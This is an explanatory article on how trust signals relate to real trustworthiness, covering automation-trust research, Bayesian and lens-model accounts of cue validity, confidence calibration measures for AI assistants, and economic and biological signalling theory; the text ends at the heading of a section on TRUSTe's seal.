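# Trust signals and trustworthiness: why calibrated trust depends on signals that track reliability, and what fails when they do not

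## How signals connect trust to trustworthiness

A trust signal is any observable feature that people take as evidence that someone or something will do what they need, such as a surgeon's diploma, a badge on an online shop, or an AI assistant's confident tone. People rely on these signals because they mostly cannot observe reliability directly when they have to decide. A patient cannot watch a surgeon's future operations before choosing, and someone who could easily check an AI assistant's answer would have had little reason to ask. Much of the research comes from engineers who studied pilots and plant operators working with automation, and another large part comes from a tradition of judgement research that the psychologist Egon Brunswik began in the mid-twentieth century.

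Many studies of trust in machines still use the definition from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent. It is the degree to which the agent will actually do what the person needs, which depends on its ability and, if it can have intentions, on whether they are good.

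Trust is an attitude that does not always lead to action. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. An experimenter who only counts how often people follow a machine is therefore measuring reliance, which has other causes besides trust.

Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Overtrust is trusting something more than it warrants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is trusting something less than it warrants, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

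They also define resolution as how much trust changes when capability changes. A person who trusts an excellent system barely more than a poor one has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows differences between the parts of a system and changes in the system over time. Someone who gives an assistant the same moderate trust for translation, which it does well, and arithmetic, which it does badly, may have the right level of trust on average but too little for translation and too much for arithmetic.

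Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. In one experiment they report, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

### From the thing itself to a person's impression of it

A system's real trustworthiness is hidden, so people have to judge it from signals. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) describe this process in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* with their trustworthiness assessment model. They adapted it from research on how people judge one another's personalities, which are also hidden and have to be inferred from clothes, talk and behaviour. In this model, an assessment is accurate only if the signals, which they call "cues", meet four conditions, two concerning the system and two concerning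 the person.

The signal has to be relevant, meaning that it tracks trustworthiness. A record of performance on the task is relevant, and the popularity of the brand much less so. A human-like manner may have no relevance, since a developer can give it to any system regardless of what the system can do, yet it often has a strong effect on people's trust. The signal also has to be available. Knowing the quality of a system's training data would help users a good deal in judging the system, but they seldom have that information. Then the person has to notice the signal, which they may not do if it is behind a faint hyperlink. Finally, the person has to weigh it properly. Lay people tend to give a few of their own experiences more weight than the results of large-scale testing, and an error early in use reduces trust in a system more than the same error later on.

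Separating these stages is useful because they need different fixes. Training users will not help if a vendor publishes nothing relevant, and more disclosure will not help much if people can already see the relevant figures but go by the friendly voice instead.

Schlicker and colleagues also argue that trustworthiness is relative to the person relying on the system. A diagnostic system with 85% accuracy may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, but not for an expert who wants 95%. They also describe a system that recognises melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient both require 90%, the system is in effect trustworthy for the first and untrustworthy for the second, so a single "trustworthy AI" label cannot be right for both. The same problem affects any second-hand signal, such as a certificate or a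 colleague's praise, because it reflects the standards of whoever gave it.

The model also allows for blameless error. A person may notice every available signal and weigh each correctly, yet still be wrong because none of them revealed the weakness. Philosophers draw a similar distinction, which *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) explains. Trust is well-grounded if it fits the facts and justified if it rests on good evidence. Someone misled by forged performance reports has justified trust that is not well-grounded, while someone who arrives at the right level of trust by luck has well-grounded trust that is not justified.

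### When a signal should raise trust

Relevance has an exact meaning in probability theory. Take a person who must judge whether some case (an answer, a shop, a job applicant) is reliable. Before any signal, the best estimate is the base rate, the share of such cases that are reliable. Bayes' rule gives the estimate after a signal. In its odds form:

$$\frac{P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{unreliable}\mid\text{signal})}=\frac{P(\text{reliable})}{P(\text{unreliable})}\times\frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{reliable})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{unreliable})}$$

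The signal affects trust only through the last fraction, which is the rate at which reliable cases give the signal divided by the rate at which unreliable cases give it. If the fraction is above 1, trust should rise. If it is exactly 1, trust should not change, however impressive the signal looks. If it is below 1, trust should fall. The usual mistake is to look only at the top of the fraction. Nearly all honest shops may have a professional-looking website, but if nearly all fraudulent ones have one too, the website is no evidence of honesty.

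An assistant that answers 70% of questions correctly might sound sure on 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and hedge on the rest. Out of 100 questions, 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones sound sure, so an answer that sounds sure is right 87.5% of the time. Of the 28 hedged answers, 7 are right, or 25%. Weighted by how often each kind of answer occurs, the two rates average to the overall 70%. The same is true of any signal, so if its presence raises calibrated trust, its absence must lower it. A user who trusts an answer more when it sounds sure, but no less when it is hedged, has misread at least one of the two.

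Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses 3, and not acting gives 0. Acting is then worthwhile only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. A user who acts on every answer loses an average of 0.20 per question, because only 70% of the answers are right. A user who acts only on the sure answers gains 0.63 per question from right answers and loses 0.27 from wrong ones, for a net gain of 0.36.

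Now suppose the developer changes the assistant's style. It is still right 70% of the time, but it sounds sure on 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Sure and hedged answers are therefore equally likely to be right, at 70%. A user who knows this abstains and earns nothing. A user who still believes that sure answers are right 87.5% of the time keeps acting on them and loses an average of 0.16 per question.

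| | Sure on 90% of right and 30% of wrong answers | Sure on 80% of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sure answer is right | 87.5% | 70% |
| Chance that a hedged answer is right | 25% | 70% |
| Earnings from acting on every answer | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Earnings from acting only on sure answers | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| Earnings of a user who knows how the signal works | 0.36 | 0 |

The assistant's ability is the same in both columns, so the differences of 0.36 for the well-informed user and 0.52 for the user who kept the old belief come entirely from the signal.

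A valid signal can also cause harm if people give it too much weight. If the loss from a wrong answer by the first assistant rises to 9, acting on an answer is worthwhile only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. A user who knows that the assistant's answers in a sure tone are right 87.5% of the time does not act on them. A user who treats the tone as near-certainty does act, and loses an average of 0.18 per question even though the signal is informative.

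Bayes' rule describes the situation at one moment. Whether a signal keeps separating the reliable from the unreliable once people rely on it depends largely on how hard it is to fake. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, warn that malicious developers can manipulate their systems' cues and that well-meaning developers can design them badly.

### The ceiling that signals put on a judge

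Real judges rarely face a single yes-or-no signal. They face several, each imperfect, and combine them somehow. Brunswik pictured the signals as a lens between the judge and a fact the judge cannot see, and later researchers turned the picture into an equation. They describe the fact by a weighted sum of the signals, using the weights that predict it best. They describe the person's judgement by a second weighted sum of the same signals, using the weights the person in effect gives them. The accuracy of the judge, which is the correlation $r_a$ between judgement and fact, then comes apart into pieces. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give it as:

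$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

$R_e$ is how well the signals, at their best weights, predict the fact, which in the trust case is the joint validity of the signals. $G$ is how closely the person's weighting matches the best one, and $R_s$ is how consistently the person applies it from case to case. $C$ is usually small and covers whatever the two weighted sums leave out, for instance a clue the researchers did not list or a signal that people use in a non-linear way.

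When $C$ is zero, accuracy is the product of the other three terms. None of them can exceed 1, so a judge's accuracy cannot exceed $R_e$. Skill and attention bring a person closer to that limit, but only better signals raise it. For the first assistant above, the correlation between sounding sure and being right is about 0.61, which is the highest accuracy any user can reach from tone alone. For the second assistant, the correlation is zero, so any user who relies on tone alone has zero accuracy, regardless of skill.

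*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) collects studies that let us separate how well the available signals could predict an outcome from how well people used them. Forty-three bank loan officers judged from financial profiles which of 60 corporations would go bankrupt, and their judgments had a correlation of 0.51 with what happened. Six experienced polygraph interpreters tried to tell truthful from untruthful responses, and their correlation was 0.23. Three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings had a correlation of practically zero with how long the patients lived. That correlation alone does not show whether the slides held too little information or the pathologists misread them, but the lens model equation is designed to separate the two explanations.

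People lose accuracy both by weighting signals wrongly and by applying their weights inconsistently. Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 task settings from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. On average, the signals allowed a correlation of 0.79 between judgement and truth, and people achieved 0.55. Matching averaged 0.81 and consistency 0.80. If judges had applied their own weights consistently, the average correlation would have been 0.64, so inconsistency alone accounts for a good part of the shortfall. Matching was also worse with more signals, at 0.71 with more than three and 0.88 with fewer. An interface with a dozen reassuring features may therefore give people more information but make them less likely to weigh it properly.

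They found that people learned best from feedback about the task, such as how strongly each signal is related to the outcome. This suggests telling users how often confident-sounding answers are right, rather than leaving them to work it out from individual right and wrong answers.

Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, object that the equation fits one fixed set of weights to each person and so cannot describe someone still learning which signals to believe. Others doubt that people weigh and add signals at all, and think they often rely on the single best one. Neither objection affects the ceiling, which depends on the signals and not on the mind using them. But the work on learning does raise a problem for trust signals, because people who know little about a setting start with the signals that stand out, whether or not those are valid.

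### Right on average, and right case by case

The correlation between trust and correctness does not show whether trust is too high or too low overall. Adding 20 points to a person's trust in every answer does not change the correlation. Researchers who study confidence therefore use one measure for its overall level and another for how well it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and the two often give different results.

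Calibration error measures level. Take many judgements with a stated confidence, sort them into $M$ groups by that confidence, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that turned out right. The error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group and $n$ is the number of judgements. A value of zero means that things trusted at 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other level of trust. The same formula applies to a person's trust in an assistant and to an assistant's confidence in its own answers.

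AUC ("area under the curve", often written AUROC) measures ranking, or discrimination, which is the ability to tell reliable cases from unreliable ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for coin-flipping and 1 for a perfect ranking.

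In the example, a user who trusts the first assistant's sure answers at 87.5% and its hedged ones at 25% has a calibration error of zero and an AUC of 0.80 (counting ties as half a win). If the same user brings these beliefs to the second assistant, the AUC drops to 0.5. The calibration error rises to 23 points, because the user overtrusts the sure answers by 17.5 points and undertrusts the hedged ones by 45. These errors mostly cancel in the average, so the user's average trust of 75% is only 5 points above the assistant's actual accuracy of 70% and looks like mild overtrust.

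Trust can be calibrated without informative signals. A user of the second assistant who knows the base rate can trust every answer at 70%, ignore the tone, and have a calibration error of exactly zero. Similarly, a model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every question "can appear well calibrated", as *CALIBER* (2026) points out, while giving no hint of which answers are likely to be wrong. But the base rate doesn't distinguish one answer from another, so a user who relies on it has an AUC of 0.5 and must treat all answers alike, which under the stakes above means acting on none of them. Trust can follow trustworthiness from case to case only when signals track reliability. The value of these signals depends on the stakes. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 1, acting on every answer would yield 0.40 per question and acting only on sure answers 0.54, so the first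 assistant's tone would add just 0.14.

People who test language models disagree about whether calibration or AUC, a measure of ranking, matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUC less useful for deployment because a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUC for nearly the same reason, since models often report their confidence on the wrong scale and this doesn't affect a measure of ranking. Much depends on whether users can correct the scale themselves. A user with enough feedback can learn that "95% sure" from a certain assistant means about 75%, but no user can use confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones if the assistant reports the same confidence for both. Most users get little feedback, though, and take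 the stated number at face value, so an inflated scale leads them to trust the answers too much.

A confidence score can do well on both calibration error and AUC and still be a weak signal. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulation with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, in which the confidence score depended only on how hard the question was and ignored the answer. The score was perfectly calibrated and had an AUC of 0.83. Such a score helps a person decide which questions to bring to the assistant, but not which of two different answers to the same question to believe. An overall AUC therefore needs to be reported with a second AUC, computed on answers to the same question.

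### Trust that depends on trustworthiness

So far a signal has counted as good if it correlates with reliability. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter standard, calling trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the person's trust would change if the system's actual capability changed and everything else stayed the same. If it would not, the trust is unwarranted, even if the system performs well and never fails anyone.

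A polished interface is correlated with better predictions because companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces. But if someone quietly made the predictions worse, the interface would look the same, and a person who judged by its look would trust the predictions just as much.

The causal definition and Bayes' rule can seem to conflict because they answer different questions. If a person knows only that a system looks expensive, and is right that expensive-looking systems are more often good, then by Bayes' rule they should raise their estimate of the system a little. Jacovi and colleagues would still call the resulting trust unwarranted. Bayes' rule determines what to believe given how signals and reliability go together now, while the causal test concerns what happens when someone changes one of them. Here, looks and quality are linked through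 a shared cause, the budget. That link breaks if a developer spends only on the screen, and a person who judges by the screen is unlikely to notice.

On their account, warranted trust can come from two sources. One is the system's reasoning, if the person can follow what the system really does and finds it sound, much as patients trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. The other is the system's behaviour, much as patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Past behaviour supports trust only to the extent that past cases resemble future ones. A record built on easy cases does create trust, but that trust is based on a different ability from the one harder cases require.

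Researchers can also use the definition to design an experiment in which they measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted. This is difficult because the researchers have to know or control how good the system is. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers and kept 96 that compared trust with a known level of ability, none of them conducted in the field. They excluded, for instance, studies that only asked whether an explanation made people trust a system more, since nobody can tell whether more trust is an improvement without knowing the system's ability.

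One weakness of the definition is that it covers only whether trust would change, not by how much or to what level. Nearly anyone's trust would change if a system started producing gibberish, including that of the person who went by the screen. Warrant is better treated as a matter of degree, as in the experiment, and even a fair degree of it does not guarantee calibration. Suppose the first assistant's accuracy falls from 70% to 40%, but it still sounds sure on 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It now sounds sure less often, so the average trust of a user who still interprets its tone in the old way falls from 70% to about 59%. By the causal test, that trust is at least partly warranted because it fell when the assistant got worse, but it fell by only 11 points while accuracy fell by 30. Sure answers are now right only two times in three, below the 75% at which acting on them breaks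 even, so a user who keeps acting on them loses an average of 0.18 per question.

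## What keeps a signal honest: school degrees, animal displays and taxi passengers

Once people use a signal to decide whom to trust, untrustworthy people have a reason to send it too. If they can send it as easily as trustworthy people can, they will, and the signal stops being informative. Yet many signals have stayed informative for generations despite this incentive. Economists and biologists separately worked out why in the 1970s, and sociologists later applied their explanation to trust between strangers.

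### A degree that teaches nothing

Economists usually trace the theory to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which starts from an employer who cannot see how able an applicant is until well after hiring. In his main example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and able ones 2. Schooling of length $y$ costs a less able worker $y$, counting money, time and effort, but an able worker only $y/2$. Spence assumes that schooling makes nobody more productive, so it can help the employer only by revealing who is able.

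Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least $y^*$ of schooling is able. They pay such people 2 and everyone else 1. Since extra schooling earns nothing more, each worker picks either none or exactly $y^*$. A less able worker keeps 1 without schooling and $2-y^*$ with it, and so stays out if $y^*$ is above 1. An able worker keeps 1 without schooling and $2-y^*/2$ with it, and so enrols if $y^*$ is below 2. Schooling separates the two groups when

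$$1<y^*<2$$

| Required schooling | Less able worker keeps, if schooled | Able worker keeps, if schooled | Who enrols (everyone keeps 1 without schooling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the able |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | No one |

If the requirement is 0.5, employers pay everyone 2, find that many of their new workers are worth only 1, and change their minds. If it is 2.5, they pay everyone 1 and find that some are worth 2. Employers find what they expected each year only if the requirement is between 1 and 2. They then have no reason to change their wages, and workers have no reason to change their choices, which Spence calls an equilibrium.

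Schooling separates the two groups only if it costs the less able more. If it cost both groups $y$, they would make the same choice. But unequal costs aren't enough. If schools offered only 1 unit or 3, no requirement would work, because 1 unit is too little to keep out the less able and 3 units would cost an able worker 1.5 to gain 1. The size of the costs matters too. If a new way of studying halved the cost for both groups, the requirement would have to be between 2 and 4 to separate them. If employers still asked for 1.5, everyone would enroll, even though schooling would still cost the less able twice as much.

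An honest signal can also make workers worse off. A schooling requirement of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, but it costs each able worker 0.95 instead of 0.55. If half the workers are able and nobody can signal, employers pay everyone the average of 1.5. With schooling as a signal, the less able get 1 and the able keep less than 1.5 after paying for school, so every worker is worse off. The able gain only if they are rare enough. If one worker in five is able, the average wage without a signal is 1.2, and an able worker who meets a requirement of 1.1 keeps 1.45.

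A schooling requirement can persist even when it doesn't help employers tell able workers from less able ones. Suppose half the workers are able, and employers assume that anyone with less than 0.4 of schooling is less able and that everyone else is average. They pay 1 to those below the line and 1.5 to those above it. Both groups enrol, since even a less able worker keeps 1.1 after the cost of schooling. Employers never meet an unschooled applicant who could prove them wrong, so the requirement persists. Any badge that everyone has come to expect can likewise become uninformative while its absence still looks suspicious.

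Spence also shows how two groups of equal ability can get stuck with different standards. Employers might require 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women. After education costs, able men keep 1.45 and able women 1.05. In both groups only able people get the required education, so employers' experience confirms both standards. Someone who demands more proof from one kind of stranger than from another may likewise never be corrected by experience.

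### Peacocks and the price of exaggeration

Biologists found the same problem in courtship. A peahen benefits from choosing a healthy mate, but even an unhealthy peacock benefits from looking healthy. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the peacock's train is an honest signal because it is a burden that a weaker male would not have survived. He later argued that waste makes a signal reliable, since only an animal with plenty has resources to waste. He called this the Handicap Principle and extended it to all communication, even between the cells of one body.

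Penn and Számadó (2019) trace the idea's history in *The Handicap Principle*. John Maynard Smith, a leading evolutionary theorist, objected that a hen who chooses a burdened mate will have burdened sons, and the proposal did not work in three early mathematical models. In 1977 Zahavi added a different idea in a two-page letter: males adjust their display to their physical state, because the same display burdens a weak male more than a strong one. This is Spence's condition applied to birds. In 1990 Alan Grafen built a model on this idea. In it, each male chooses how much to advertise, better males end up advertising more, and females judge them correctly. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right about handicaps. Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi, and the principle entered the textbooks.

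Penn and Számadó accept Grafen's model but reject his conclusion. The males in it are honest because a weak male who exaggerated would lose more than he gained, and this would hold whether or not honest males gave anything up to advertise. In Grafen's model they do give something up, but only because he also assumed that the worst males don't advertise and give up nothing.

Suppose, in Spence's example, that able students enjoy school so much that it costs them nothing, while less able students still bear a cost of $y$. Any schooling requirement above 1 then separates the two groups perfectly, and the able students waste nothing by signalling.

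Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved the point in general. They treat a signal as a request, such as a chick's call for food. Let $\hat z$ be the amount the receiver would willingly give a sender of quality $q$ if the receiver knew $q$, and let $z$ be the amount the sender requests. $B$ is the sender's gain from receiving $z$, and $T$ is every other effect that signalling has on the sender. When the two simply add up, the sender does best by requesting exactly $\hat z$ if

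$$T(q,z)=D(q)-B'(\hat z)\,(z-\hat z)-\left(\tfrac12 B''(\hat z)+\varepsilon\right)(z-\hat z)^2+\dots$$

Adding $B$ makes most of this cancel, and near $\hat z$ the sender's total is

$$B(\hat z)+D(q)-\varepsilon\,(z-\hat z)^2+\dots$$

Honesty requires only that a sender lose by requesting a little more or a little less than $\hat z$, which is true as long as $\varepsilon$ is positive. $D(q)$ is what an honest sender loses or gains by signalling. It doesn't affect whether a sender benefits from exaggerating, so it can be a loss, zero or a gain. When the effects multiply, as when a display lowers a male's chance of living long enough to breed, the terms are no longer independent, but there are still honest signals that involve no loss to the sender.

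Measurements on animals fit this account better than they fit the Handicap Principle. Chicks use far less energy on begging calls than theorists expected, and peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports an experiment in which 196 students in Budapest played senders and receivers. Every sender wanted a prize of 1,200 forints, and receivers did well only if they gave it to high-quality senders. In the conditions designed to produce honesty, switching from the weak signal to the strong one cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints, more than the prize, and cost high-quality senders 200. The experimenters also varied whether the strong signal left an honest sender 100 forints poorer, no worse off or 100 forints richer. The cost of switching affected honesty much more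 than what honest senders paid or gained, and signalling was very honest even when honest senders made money from the strong signal.

A signal can also be honest because some senders gain more from it than others. Calling may take the same effort for two chicks, but the hungry one gains more from the food, so if calling takes the right amount of effort, only the hungry one calls. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) gives a human example: when two people must make the same sacrifice to show commitment, only the one who expects the relationship to last finds it worthwhile.

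Some signals need no such balance because an animal physically cannot fake them. A toad's croak and a stag's roar reveal body size because the sound depends on the anatomy that produces it. Biologists call such a signal an index, but Spence uses the word for any feature an applicant cannot change, such as sex, even if it reveals nothing about ability.

It is often hard to tell whether faking a signal is impossible or just does the faker more harm than good. Some researchers held that weak stags cannot roar like strong ones, and others that they could, but that the harm to them would outweigh the benefit. Penn and Számadó advise calling a signal an index only provisionally until someone has found the physical constraint that prevents faking. Even a real constraint covers only the known ways of producing a feature, so a deep croak that normally requires a large toad can also come from a loudspeaker.

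### The taxi driver and the mimic

A taxi driver who picks up a stranger at night has little except looks, manner and the place of the pickup to judge whether the passenger will pay or rob the driver. The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta used situations like this to argue that trust involves two separate problems. The driver has to decide whether the passenger is trustworthy, and also whether the visible signs of trustworthiness can themselves be trusted. The second problem arises because mimics copy the signs of trustworthiness without being trustworthy. Gambetta later studied the question with Heather Hamill among drivers in Belfast and New York, two cities where passengers had robbed and killed drivers.

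Suppose 10 of every 1,000 night passengers intend robbery, and 600 of the 990 honest ones phone for a cab from home while the rest hail one in the street. If only one of the ten robbers phones from a house, about 1 in 600 callers is a robber, compared with about 1 in 44 street passengers. A driver who takes only callers avoids nine of the ten robbers.

Robbers can learn this too. If five in ten start phoning from a house, perhaps an empty one, the risk from a caller rises to about one in 120 and the risk from a street passenger falls to about one in 80. Phoning is then a weaker sign, but the driver still does better by heeding it. Once six in ten robbers phone, about the same share as among honest passengers, phoning no longer helps the driver tell them apart. A driver who learned the sign earlier cannot notice the change until the losses mount.

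How far robbers go in imitating honest passengers depends on how difficult or risky each sign is to copy. Almost anyone can put on a clean shirt, but few robbers could bring along a small child, and giving an address when calling a taxi may lead the police to the caller. A sensible driver therefore gives more weight to signs that would be awkward for a robber to copy.

Many of these signs start out as by-products. An honest caller phones from home because they happen to be there, not to reassure anyone. *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Székely, 2014) examines what happens when people discover that others are judging them by their past behaviour. In its experiment, people first shared out money without knowing what would follow, and their generosity was then used as evidence in a trust game. Generosity is better evidence when people don't expect it to be judged,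 because those who lack the trait have no reason to fake it. Once people know that a habit counts in their favour, it becomes a signal and needs something to keep it honest.

Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013), in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, give the example of a used-car dealer who offers a three-year guarantee. A dealer in bad cars cannot afford to offer one, but a dealer in good cars can, because few customers will ever claim on it. The guarantee is therefore an honest signal that costs the honest dealer almost nothing.

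In their model, people differ in how long they expect a relationship to last. Suppose one round of honest dealing is worth 10 to each side. Cheating brings the cheat 25 once, but the victim loses 10 and the relationship ends. Someone with an 80% chance of another round after each one can expect 50 in total from honest dealing, so they prefer honesty. Someone with a 30% chance can expect about 14, so they prefer to cheat. Now suppose either person can make a costly, visible gesture before the other side decides whether to trust them, as a new employee does by moving house to be near the job. A gesture that costs between 25 and 50 separates the two types, because a cheat would lose by making it and an honest partner would still gain.

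Whether the gesture helps everyone depends on how common honest people are. With these payoffs, trusting a stranger without a signal is worthwhile if more than one in six strangers is honest. If one in ten is honest, nobody trusts without a signal, and a gesture costing 30 raises the expected joint gain per meeting from 0 to 7. If half are honest, people would trust anyway, and requiring the gesture lowers the joint gain from 57.5 to 35.

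Przepiorka and Diekmann ran laboratory experiments in Britain, Russia and Switzerland and found that giving people a chance to signal did not raise overall trust, and under some conditions lowered it. They attributed this to the many participants who honoured trust even though the payoffs favoured cheating. When most people are trustworthy, requiring proof can cost more than the cheating it prevents.

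### When talk costs nothing

Saying "you can trust me" takes no trouble, unlike phoning for a taxi from a house. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoffs. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can convey information even when the speaker could gain by lying, and that how much it can convey depends on how closely the two sides' interests match.

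A mechanic can see how many hours of work a car needs, and any number from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The customer wants to buy exactly that many hours, and the mechanic wants to sell one more. For both, the harm grows with the square of the distance from the number they want. If the customer believed exact figures, the mechanic would report 5 hours for a car that needs 4. The customer would learn to subtract one, and the mechanic would then add two, so the mechanic could not be relied on to report exact figures honestly.

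Vague words can be reliable even when the mechanic wants to sell more hours than the car needs. Suppose the mechanic says only "a small job" or "a big job", and the customer takes the first to mean under 3 hours and the second to mean over 3. The customer's best guess is then 1.5 hours for a small job and 6.5 for a big one. A mechanic looking at a car that needs 2 hours would like to sell 3. Since 1.5 is closer to 3 than 6.5 is, the mechanic does better by truthfully saying "a small job". For a car that needs exactly 3 hours, the two are equally good for the mechanic, and above that "a big job" is better. The customer can rely on the words but learns much less than the mechanic knows.

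The closer an adviser's interests are to those of the person taking the advice, the more precise honest advice can be. If the mechanic wanted to sell only 0.4 hours too many, they could honestly use up to four categories. With no bias, they could give the exact figure, and with a bias of 2.5 hours or more, nothing they said would help the customer.

Consequences outside the conversation, such as losing another deal, can also deter lying. In the trust game above, honesty is the better choice for anyone with more than a 60% chance of another round. This works only if the customer eventually finds out the truth and can go elsewhere. Spence applied his theory to job seekers because they look for work too seldom to build a reputation, and he regarded the cost of schooling as a substitute for one. Wojtowicz and DeDeo similarly argue that newcomers and people in places with weak institutions have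 to prove what others could simply state.

A penalty can also keep a signal honest. Magnus Enquist modelled two animals competing for food or territory, each of which can announce without effort that it is strong. A weak animal that bluffs will sometimes scare off another weak one and sometimes provoke a strong one into a fight. If it loses more from the fight than it gains from the bluff, only the strong announce strength. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* (Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues, 2017) attributes the honesty of a changeable visual signal in cooperative cichlid fish to the way other fish react to it. People may also punish themselves for misleading others. *Meaningful talk* (Streb and Torrens, 2010) models a market for goods whose defects only the seller knows, and finds that bargaining in which words mean nothing disappears once misrepresentation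 is costly to the speaker.

### Checking, and living with some fakes

The remaining safeguard is for the receiver to test the claim. Wojtowicz and DeDeo borrow from cryptography the idea of a proof of knowledge, a procedure in which someone who has the knowledge can always convince the tester and someone who lacks it almost never can. The tester has the advantage of choosing the questions. An impostor with an even chance of answering each of ten unrelated questions correctly has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Exams and technical interviews are less strict versions of this procedure, and they fail if somebody else can supply the answers.

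People don't need to check every claim if liars are penalized when caught. Suppose a liar gains 1 when believed and loses $F$ when caught, and others check each claim with probability $f$. The liar then loses on average if $F$ is greater than $(1-f)/f$. The penalty has to exceed the gain if people check half of all claims, and 19 times the gain if they check one in twenty.

| What sustains honesty | Why faking does not pay | Example | How it breaks down |
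|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal cost or benefit | Faking costs more than it brings in | Schooling, a car guarantee | Faking becomes cheaper, or being believed becomes more valuable |
| Physical dependence | The faker lacks what produces the feature | A toad's croak | Someone finds another way to produce it |
| Shared interest | Misleading the other side gains nothing | A mechanic with no extra hours to sell | Interests drift apart |
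| Penalty | Victims retaliate or take their custom elsewhere | Bluffing before a fight | The faker escapes or never returns |
| Checking | The receiver tests the claim | An exam | Checks are too rare, or the receiver cannot judge the result |

Many real signals rely on more than one of these. A guarantee is a costly signal only if a court or the dealer's reputation makes the dealer pay up. Even with the best-protected signals, some fakes usually succeed, and theorists have asked how many there can be before the signal stops working.

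Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, study a game in which a child may beg and a parent decides whether to hand over food. Suppose 30 children in 100 are needy. A needy child loses 0.8 by going unfed, and a healthy one loses 0.4. A child loses 0.1 by begging, and the parent loses 0.3 by giving up the food. Each counts the other's gains and losses at half, as close relatives do in evolutionary models. The parent would like to feed only the needy, but the loss from begging is not enough to deter healthy children.

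The outcome is a mixture that biologists call a hybrid equilibrium. All 30 needy children beg, and so do 30 of the 70 healthy ones. Half of the children who beg are therefore needy, compared with 30% of all children and none of the silent ones. Parents feed two beggars in five. If more healthy children begged, parents would lose on average by feeding beggars and would stop. If fewer did, parents would feed every beggar, and healthy children would benefit from begging again.

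Begging remains informative despite the fakes, and needy children get food they would otherwise never receive. The parent benefits much less, because faking has spread until half the beggars are fakes and feeding one exactly breaks even. The taxi driver was better off because robbers had only partly learned to phone from a house, so the driver still gained by trusting that sign.

Kane and Zollman ran simulations with 1,000 random sets of payoffs and 1,000 random starting populations for each. Populations often failed to evolve a fully honest signal even when one was possible, and they evolved a partly honest one considerably more often. When children had both a signal with a large fitness penalty that could be fully honest and one with a small penalty that could not, populations were far more likely to settle on the one with the small penalty, even though some children faked it.

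## Website trust seals, the browser padlock and X's blue checkmark

Someone shopping on an unfamiliar website sees only what its owner chooses to display, and a fraudulent owner can copy almost all of it from honest sites. Badges are meant to help by showing that a third party, such as a certification company, browser or social network, has confirmed something about the site or account, so the visitor only has to recognise the symbol. TRUSTe's certification seal, the browser padlock and Twitter's blue checkmark all became widely known, and all ended up misleading people, for different reasons.

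### TRUSTe's seal

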